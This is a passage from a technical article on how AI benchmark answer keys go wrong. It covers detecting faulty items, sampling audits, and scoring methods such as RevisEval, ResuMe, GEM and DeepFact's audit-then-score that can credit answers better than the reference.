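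2. Calculate how strongly each question's results correlate with results on the rest of the test.
3. Treat negative values as suspicious, and rank the questions with the most suspicious first.
4. Have experts review the questions in that order. The researchers' experts reviewed the top 50 on each of nine benchmarks.

For step 2, the researchers tested three statistics. The item-total correlation correlates models' results on a question with their total scores. The scalability coefficient sums the question's covariances with every other question and divides the result by a measure of chance variation.

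The third statistic is the average tetrachoric correlation, which the researchers used to choose questions for the experts. For each pair of questions, this correlation is an estimate of how strongly the skills needed to answer them correlate, assuming that a model answers a question correctly when its underlying skill passes some threshold. Let n₁₁ be the number of models that are right on both questions, n₀₀ the number wrong on both, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers right on only the first or only the second. The correlation is negative if n₁₁ × n₀₀ is less than n₁₀ × n₀₁. For Q5 and Q2 in the table, no model is right on both or wrong on both, two are right only on Q5, and three are right only on Q2. The products are 0 and 6, so the correlation is negative.

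The item-total correlation is easier to work out by hand. Without Q5, models A to E score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and on Q5 they score 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The average product of the two scores is 0.2, and the product of their averages is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the covariance is −0.6. Dividing by the standard deviations, 1.41 and 0.49, gives the −0.87 in the table. The Stanford version includes Q5 in the total score and gives −0.72.

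A negative correlation is suspicious only if the whole test measures a single ability, because then models that do well on one question should tend to do well on the others. A sound question that tests a different skill, such as one about Icelandic grammar in a maths exam, can also have a negative correlation.

Experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 questions (84%) on one of the nine benchmarks, and the rate was lower on the other eight. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) wrongly gives 84% as the result across all nine. The researchers also tested the three statistics on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in which earlier reviewers had found 88 faulty questions out of 997. All three did better than simpler measures of disagreement between models, but each missed some faulty questions that the others found. The expert who reviewed the flagged questions also found 16 faulty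 ones that the earlier reviewers had missed.

A confirmed fault is often in the grading rather than the reference. The Stanford AI Lab reports that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were faulty, and that 93% of the faults were in the grading. That leaves about one wrong reference and one ambiguous question. In one case, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Evaluators should therefore fix the grader before using these correlations to look for wrong references.

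The method also needs a large and varied set of models, and the researchers recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* page offers results for 180 models on 21,905 questions, but the highest-scoring model is a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. If all of these models fail a question, as on Q6, its correlation is undefined, even if a newer model's answer would show that the reference is wrong.

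### Splitting scores by expert agreement

If several experts answered each question when the test was written, evaluators can, without using any models, see which references were disputed. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share of experts who chose the majority answer. If four out of five chose it, agreement is 0.8. The paper reports scores separately for each level of agreement.

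They tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists and several models labelled the same X-rays. The table shows how often they matched the majority of the first five on whether the image contained a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker.

| Radiologists in the majority | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
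| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% |

The radiologists led by only 5 points on the disputed images but by 26 points where the original five had all agreed. Disputed references can also hide differences between models. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 where the experts agreed least, although Gemini 3 was better where they were unanimous.

Some of these groups are too small to support a conclusion. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists' F1 lead over Gemini 3 grew from 2 points overall to 35 on the unanimous images. But only six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could produce most of the gap.

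A 3–2 majority among five radiologists is an unreliable reference. If each radiologist has a 60% chance of choosing the majority label, a new panel of five would reach the opposite majority 32% of the time. If that chance were 80%, the new panel would do so 6% of the time. Evaluators should report scores on disputed questions separately and send those questions for review first.

Expert agreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the experts share, and the majority may be wrong when a minority knows more. Measuring agreement also requires several independent answers per question. Elangovan and colleagues warn against treating a single expert's answer as full agreement, because the level of agreement is unknown. For free-text answers, evaluators must also group equivalent answers before counting them.

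### Why evaluators must also check accepted answers

Reviewing only a model's failures, as Ansari and colleagues did in their physics audit of Humanity's Last Exam, can raise its score but never lower it. If experts find that model A's answer p was right on both Q5 and Q6, A's score rises from 4/6 to 6/6. If the reference for Q1 is also wrong, A's true score is 5/6, but nobody checks Q1. The same review can lower other models' scores, as it does for model D, which loses its mark on Q5.

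One remedy is to flag suspect references using models that are not under test, preferably ones from other developers. A tested model's answers then don't affect which of its own failures experts review. Some bias remains, because accurate models tend to share mistakes.

Evaluators should therefore also review a random sample of the unflagged questions, including those with accepted answers. Let F be the number of flagged questions, all of which experts review, and U the number of unflagged ones, of which they review a random n. For a given model, let G_F be the number of flagged questions on which its answer changes from wrong to right, minus the number on which it changes from right to wrong. Let G_n be the same count for the sample. Then

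change in score = (G_F + U × G_n / n) / (F + U)

Suppose that 80 of 1,000 questions are flagged, and the model gains 30 marks on them. In a random sample of 230 of the other 920 questions, one answer changes from wrong to right and three change from right to wrong. G_n is then −2, which scales up to a loss of 8 marks on all 920 questions. The model's score rises by 2.2 percentage points, rather than the 3 points it would gain from the flagged questions alone. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 1 to 3.5 points, because the sample contains only four changes.

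When errors are rare, a random sample contains few of them. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes this problem with job postings that an AI labelled. Even though the AI missed 55% of the relevant postings, a random sample of 250 would contain only about 18 misses. The researchers recommend sampling more heavily where errors are likely. For references, that could mean sampling more questions that only one expert answered or that come from subjects with many known errors.

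Evaluators who oversample suspect categories must weight the results. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) checked an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark in which two rounds of review by language models had agreed on 1,400 tasks. People reviewed 90 of these tasks without seeing the earlier labels and changed two labels, or 2.2%. But both came from a category that the researchers had oversampled, taking 25 of its 149 tasks. After weighting by category size, the estimated error rate was (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%.

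A simple random sample is enough to estimate how common errors are. *SALUS* (2026) did this for BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. Reviewers checked 200 of 1,534 tasks and found errors in 68, or 34%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 41%. BIRD's maintainers later updated the benchmark after their own manual review, but they changed only 21 of those 68 tasks.

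## Choosing a scoring method that can reward an answer better than the reference

Evaluators who find that some references are worse than the answers being graded can improve the references, change how the grader uses them, or grade without them. This table compares six methods on the tides question, where the stored reference is "gravity of the Moon" and the better answer also includes the Sun.

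| Method | Can the better answer outscore a copy of the stored reference? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect better or more references | Yes, if a better reference replaces the old one | Writers' or translators' fees |
| Revise each answer and use the revision as its reference | Yes, if the reviser knows about the Sun | Two model calls per answer |
| Add a bonus for beating the reference | Yes, if the bonus outweighs the lost similarity | An extra trained metric |
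| Measure how well the answer predicts the reference | Not on one question, but a better model can rank higher over many | Access to a model's token probabilities |
| Judge without a reference | Yes, if the judge knows about the Sun | More judging errors on hard questions |
| Let models contest the reference | Yes, once an auditor accepts the evidence | Expert time for each dispute |

### Better references, or more of them

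Paying for the best possible reference doesn't always produce the scores that agree best with human raters. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) compared four Czech translations of the same English news. Three were commercial translations of increasing quality, and the fourth was the version that expert translators had perfected for the earlier study of optimal references. The study scored systems from WMT's 2020 competition with six metrics, changing only the reference, and measured how often each metric's preferences matched those of human raters. A value of 1 means that a metric always preferred the same translation as the raters, and 0 means that it was wrong as often as right.

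| Reference | Average agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Weakest commercial translation | 0.129 |
| Middle commercial translation | 0.141 |
| Best commercial translation | 0.154 |
| Version perfected by experts | 0.147 |
| All four, with the scores averaged | 0.166 |

The perfected version cost the most but made a slightly worse reference than the best commercial translation. The experts had often restructured sentences to suit Czech word order, so their version had less in common with the systems' more literal output. For the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best", the same machine translation scored anywhere from 10 to 100 BLEU depending on which good reference the metric used, and it scored 10 against the best human translation. Zouhar and Bojar expect perfected references to work better for large language models, whose translations are more fluent.

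Using several references raised average agreement, but references beyond the seventh added little. Cheap corrections also helped, and the combined agreement rose to 0.177 when bilingual people with no translation training edited the four versions. If the budget is only two or three times the price of the cheapest set, Zouhar and Bojar advise upgrading some references before buying a second one for every sentence. Their evidence comes from one small dataset in one language pair, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

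Extra references do not remove the ceiling on similarity scores. Suppose the list for the tides question contains both "gravity of the Moon" and "gravity of the Moon and the Sun". Each answer has a token F1 of 1 against the reference it matches and 0.75 against the other, so both answers score 0.875 if the evaluator averages the two scores and 1 if the evaluator takes the higher one. The better answer scores higher only if the evaluator deletes the weaker reference. Collecting references is therefore most useful when the existing ones are incomplete and people can still write answers as good as the models'.

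When a question has many valid answers, evaluators can also take new references from the models' output. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) asked models to find places where a scientific paper and its code disagree. The researchers checked 224 findings that matched no reference, and confirmed 60 of GPT-5's 70, 48 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 51, and 69 of GPT-OSS 20B's 103. Adding the substantial confirmed findings to the original references gave 129 known mismatches in 20 papers. The longer list favours the three models that contributed to it, because nobody checked what other models had found.

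### When a model writes the references

Language models can write hundreds of references cheaply, but these references may favour models from the same family. Loem, Imajo and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage in *Khmer PFGen-Bench*, using 50 questions in Khmer. They collected 18,274 references from models in nine families, each consisting of one developer's models and any that others fine-tuned from them. Their program scores answers without an LLM judge, rewarding them for character sequences that are common in the references and for required keywords.

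One experiment started with 40 references per question, ten from each of four model families, then replaced one family's ten with references from an outside family. The model that had written the removed references lost about 0.03 to 0.05 on a score that runs roughly from 0 to 1. When the researchers replaced a different family's references, scores changed by less than 0.01. Other models in the removed family also scored lower, especially GPT, Gemini and Claude models. The benchmark's leaderboard therefore excludes a model's own references when scoring it, but keeps those from other models in its family, so some of the advantage remains.

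Baumgärtner and Gurevych found no such bias. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each described the same 80 mismatches between papers and code, and an LLM judge scored 22 models against each set of descriptions. On average, the models scored 0.2 percentage points higher against GPT-5's descriptions. The largest difference for any model was 3.7 points, or three mismatches. OpenAI's closed models did no better against GPT-5's descriptions than against Gemini's.

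The difference is probably due in large part to how the two benchmarks grade answers. Khmer PFGen-Bench compares character sequences, so a model scores higher when its phrasing matches the references. The judge in SciCoQA compares meanings, and it reached the same verdict with either description in 97.7% of cases. People had also reported and checked the mismatches beforehand, so GPT-5 and Gemini chose only the wording of the descriptions.

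In the second part of SciCoQA, GPT-5 also chose the content, by altering code so that it no longer matched the paper. GPT-5 found 70.0% of these alterations but only 41.3% of the real mismatches, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 56.4% and 46.7%. GPT-5 therefore led by 13.6 points on the mismatches it had created, but trailed on the real ones. Baumgärtner and Gurevych acknowledge that GPT-5 may have benefited from creating the test. When evaluators use model-written references, people should decide the content, the grader should compare meanings, and no model should be scored against references written by a model from its own family.

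Model-written references can also be wrong. In a separate check, Loem and colleagues judged only 52% of Gemma-4-31B's Khmer references valid, even though they had all passed automatic filters. The benchmark's scores agreed with a native speaker's ranking in 97.4% of comparisons between a frontier model and a small one, but in only 59.8% of comparisons between two frontier models, where guessing would give 50%. References like these can help separate strong models from weak ones, but are little help in ranking the strong ones.

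### Revising an answer into its own reference

An evaluator can have a language model improve each answer and use the improved version as the reference, instead of storing one in advance. This resembles the use of closest-gold references in grammar correction. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to open-ended tasks. The reviser receives the instruction, the answer and the grading criteria. A judge then scores the original answer, using the revision as the reference. When two answers are being compared, the reviser rewrites one chosen at random and uses the other as guidance.

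On the tides question, a good reviser would leave "gravity of the Moon and the Sun" unchanged, giving it a token F1 of 1. It would add the Sun to "gravity of the Moon", giving that answer 0.75, so the better answer would now score higher. But a reviser that wrongly treated the Moon as the only cause of tides would delete the Sun, and the better answer would lose marks again.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 as both reviser and judge. The table shows how often the judge chose the same answer as people did in three sets of paired answers.

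| What the judge saw | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| No reference, majority of three verdicts | 81.2% | 71.9% | 74.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4's own answer as reference | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Revised answer as reference | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% | 78.1% |

Revision takes two model calls, but extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, since three verdicts without a reference did worse. In one AlpacaFarm example, the task was to classify "Happy, Joyful" into the correct word group. One answer was "Happy -> Emotions" and the better one was "Emotions". When the reference was GPT-4's own answer, "synonyms", the judge faulted both answers and picked the worse one. With the revised reference, "Emotions", it picked the better one.

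The method helps most where valid answers vary widely. For story endings, the judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.24 without a reference, 0.18 with a human reference and 0.25 with a revised one. Using a human ending that took the story in another direction was worse than using no reference. For translation, where good answers resemble one another, the correlation was 0.41 with human references and about the same with revised ones.

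The reviser's ability matters more than revising itself. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B judge averaged 65.9% with references revised by Llama, 68.8% with GPT-4's direct answers and 70.4% with references revised by GPT-4. If the candidate is stronger than the reviser, the revision may be worse than the candidate's answer, and scoring against it would again penalise the better output. Evaluators can test for this by having people compare a sample of answers with their revisions, without knowing which is which.

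### Adding a bonus for beating the reference

Noh, Oh and Jung (2024), in *Beyond Reference*, keep the stored reference but remove the ceiling. Their translation metric, ResuMe, takes the source text s, the reference r and the candidate c. It predicts how much better or worse the candidate is than the reference, on a scale from −1 to 1. The evaluator adds this prediction to the score from an ordinary metric M, using a weight λ:

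final score = M(s, r, c) + λ × ResuMe(s, r, c)

To learn when to give a positive score, ResuMe needs examples of candidates that beat their references. The available data had no such labels, so Noh and colleagues created them by swapping the candidate and the reference. They took human ratings of machine translations from 2017 to 2020, rescaled them from 0 to 1, and assumed that every human reference deserved a 1. A machine translation rated 0.7 then provides two training examples. The target score is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 when the human translation is the reference, and 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 when the two are swapped.

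One sentence used to test ResuMe is a Russian proverb about a cat that loves milk but has a short snout. The reference is a flawed translation that says "the fish is short", and the candidate is an expert's correction that says "the snout is too short". BERTScore gives the flawed translation 0.997 when comparing it with itself, but gives the correction only 0.965. ResuMe adds 0.134 to the correction's score, which raises it to 1.099 and puts it ahead of the flawed translation.

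The result depends on the weight, λ. Noh and colleagues used λ = 0.2 in their main experiments. If 0.134 is the unweighted prediction, that weight would add only 0.027, so the correction would score 0.992 and still lose. They found that weights below 0.5 suited most trained metrics, while weights near 1 suited most others.

The researchers ran the same kind of test on a whole dataset of machine translations and expert corrections. With the uncorrected version as the reference, ResuMe scored the correction higher in 59% of cases, compared with 1% for COMET, 3% for BERTScore and 7% for UniTE. Trained metrics such as COMET can score a candidate above a copy of its reference, but they almost never did in this test.

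The 59% is hard to interpret alone, because a metric that gave every candidate a bonus would reach 100%. Agreement with expert ratings is a better check, since undeserved bonuses would lower it. This table shows that agreement averaged over three language pairs from 2022, on a scale similar to the one for the Czech references.

| Metric | Alone | With ResuMe |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.117 | 0.232 |
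| BERTScore | 0.248 | 0.307 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.307 | 0.367 |
| COMET | 0.312 | 0.326 |
| UniTE | 0.345 | 0.356 |

Agreement rose for every metric, but part of the gain may not come from rewarding candidates that are better than the reference. ResuMe is a trained metric that reads the source text, so adding it to BLEU would probably raise agreement even if no candidate were better than its reference.

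Another weakness of the training method is that the better translation in every example is the human one, so ResuMe could learn to reward signs of human writing instead of quality. The test on corrected translations can't rule this out, because people made the corrections. There is some evidence against it, since with ResuMe the combined scores ranked GPT-4 first for English into Chinese, above the system that had won the 2022 competition. Noh and colleagues also say that the assumption of perfect references needs rethinking for newer data, in which more of the translations come from language models.

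ResuMe suits evaluators who must keep an existing translation metric and want to reduce its bias. Before using ResuMe on current systems, they should retrain it on cases where raters scored both the reference and the candidate, including those where the candidate scored higher. The annual WMT competitions have produced many such ratings since 2022.

### Treating the reference as evidence

A reference can also be useful without being a standard to match. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, treat it as another person's attempt at the same task. Their metric, GEM, measures how much the candidate x helps a language model to predict the reference y:

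score = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

Suppose the language model gives the reference a probability of 1 in 1,000 before it sees the candidate and 1 in 10 afterwards. The probability has risen by a factor of 100, so the score is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. An irrelevant candidate would leave the probability unchanged and score 0. The average score over many tasks estimates the mutual information between the candidates and the references, which is how much one set reveals about the other.

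Style can also make a text easier to predict, so GPT-4o first rewrites both texts in a standard form. A variant, GEM-S, also gives the language model a short summary of the task, such as a paper's abstract, so that repeating the summary's content does not raise the candidate's score.

Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a better model scores at least as high as a worse one even if the references are poor. If model L's answers are model H's answers with random noise added, the noise can remove information about the reference but can't add any, so L can't outscore H by more than a small error in the probability estimates. H can therefore rank above L even when both are better than the references.

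The guarantee does not cover two models that are good at different things. It also assumes that, for a given task, the candidate and the reference are independent. A model that learned the same mistakes as the reference's author breaks this assumption and may score higher as a result. On a single question, a copy of the reference still predicts the reference best, so the tides answer gets no credit for adding the Sun.

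In one test, an instructor graded about 180 peer reviews of students' project proposals. GEM-S had a rank correlation of 0.48 with those grades, compared with 0.54 for a GPT-4o judge without a reference and −0.06 for BERTScore. Xu and colleagues then altered expert reviews of 300 conference papers and recorded how the scores changed, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM-S |
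|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.41 |
| Replace it with a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.07 |

The judge detected missing sentences more readily, but it preferred a fluent review by a model that had seen only the abstract. GEM-S is therefore a good choice for ranking models on tasks without a single right answer, such as reviewing papers, especially if developers might tune their models to raise a judge's scores. It is poorly suited to deciding whether a particular answer is correct.

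### Judging without a reference

Scoring without a reference avoids the reference's errors, but the grader then depends entirely on its own knowledge. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that, for any source text, the output a reference-free metric would score highest acts as a pseudo-reference, and the metric penalises better outputs for differing from it.

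Researchers tested three reference-free metrics by searching for the outputs that each one scored highest. One metric, Prism-src, scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it. In one German sentence, a man isn't ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater", a bad hangover, though "Kater" can also mean a male cat. Prism-src scored the human translation at −1.6 and a version in which the man "has only one powerful cat" higher, at −0.4.

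The researchers then compared systems' reference-free scores with their similarity to these pseudo-references. The correlations averaged 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval, a metric for summaries. Each metric thus tended to give higher scores to systems whose output resembled the output it rated highest. COMET-QE was less biased against human translations than Prism-src, probably because its training data included human ratings of them.

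Deutsch and colleagues tested metrics and systems that are now old, and they had no human ratings of the outputs they found. They used reference-based metrics to show that many of these outputs were mediocre, but those metrics have the opposite bias, towards the human reference. Even if their argument holds, a judge may be able to recognise an answer better than one it could write. For example, it may be able to check a proof that it couldn't find. Reference-free judging works best on such tasks, where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

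On other tasks, a judge without a reference may accept a plausible wrong answer, the risk named in the title of a July 2026 paper, *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Chandak and colleagues' work on answer matching provides the clearest argument for keeping references. One judge had an alignment score of 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. But the comparison depends on the references being correct, and judges do worse with a wrong reference than with none.

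Evaluators can estimate whether a judge would make more errors with references or without them. A judge that always follows the reference is wrong when it rejects a correct answer or accepts one that repeats the reference's mistake. If it makes no other errors, its error rate is e(a_f + g), using the symbols from the loss formula. For example, if 10% of references are wrong, and the model answers 90% of those questions correctly and repeats the wrong reference on 2%, the rate is 9.2%. A judge without references would then be more accurate only if its error rate were below 9.2%, which evaluators can check by having experts grade a sample of answers.

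### How much expert work a judge can replace

If neither kind of judge is reliable enough alone, evaluators can combine a judge's verdicts with a smaller number of expert verdicts. The judge grades every answer, experts grade a random sample, and the evaluators use that sample to correct the judge's average. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', this reduces the number of expert verdicts needed for a given precision by a fraction ρ².

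Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

Suppose, for example, that a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is right 90% of the time. At best, the judge rejects all the wrong answers and an equal number of correct ones. Only half of its rejections are right, and ρ² is 0.44. An evaluator who would have needed 1,000 expert verdicts still needs about 560, and more if the judge misses some wrong answers.

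Bad references can make a judge weak in this sense even if it matches answers perfectly. Suppose 10% of references are wrong, and a model is 95% accurate and repeats 2% of the wrong references. A judge that always follows the references gives the right verdict 90.3% of the time, which makes it less accurate than the model. ρ² is then 0.29, and the evaluator still needs about 710 of the 1,000 expert verdicts. Improving the references would save more expert time than improving the judge's matching.

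### Letting models contest the reference

A model that finds a mistake in the answer key can help to correct it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, turn this into a procedure that they call audit-then-score. They developed it at Amazon for testing AI fact checkers on long research reports written by AI. Each reference is a verdict on whether the literature supports a claim, and the procedure works as follows:

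1. The evaluator stores a written rationale with each reference.
2. A model that disagrees with a reference submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor, who can be a human expert, compares the model's case with the stored rationale.
4. If the model has the stronger case, the auditor changes the reference.
5. The evaluator scores the model against the revised references.

The researchers hid claims with known answers among the others to measure the experts' accuracy. Unaided specialists with PhD-level training got 60.8% of these right. After four rounds of audit-then-score, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains that an expert who starts from scratch must find and interpret all the evidence, while an auditor can compare two finished arguments. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from having experts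 audit and how much from the models' evidence or the repeated rounds.

Like any audit of a model's failures, this procedure can favour the model whose challenges prompt it. Amazon's fact checker, DeepFact-Eval, challenged the references and was then tested against them. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 as its underlying model, compared with 69.1% for an earlier research system and 58.5% for the best traditional fact checker. Some of that lead could come from the audit. Evaluators can reduce this bias by letting every tested model submit challenges and also sending auditors a random sample of undisputed references.

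*DeepFact* sets out safeguards for future updates, in which AI will do most of the auditing. Only a model that beats the current references on the hidden claims can trigger an audit. The paper also calls for experts to re-audit the benchmark whenever accumulated changes exceed 5% of its verdicts (about 47 of 944), because the references could gradually drift towards the challengers' style of reasoning.

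Audit-then-score records every change to the references and applies it to all models, unlike a judge that overrules references on its own. It needs experts for each new round, so it suits difficult tests that will stay in use for years.

It also becomes more efficient as models improve, because a larger share of their rejected answers are correct and auditors spend less time on bad challenges.
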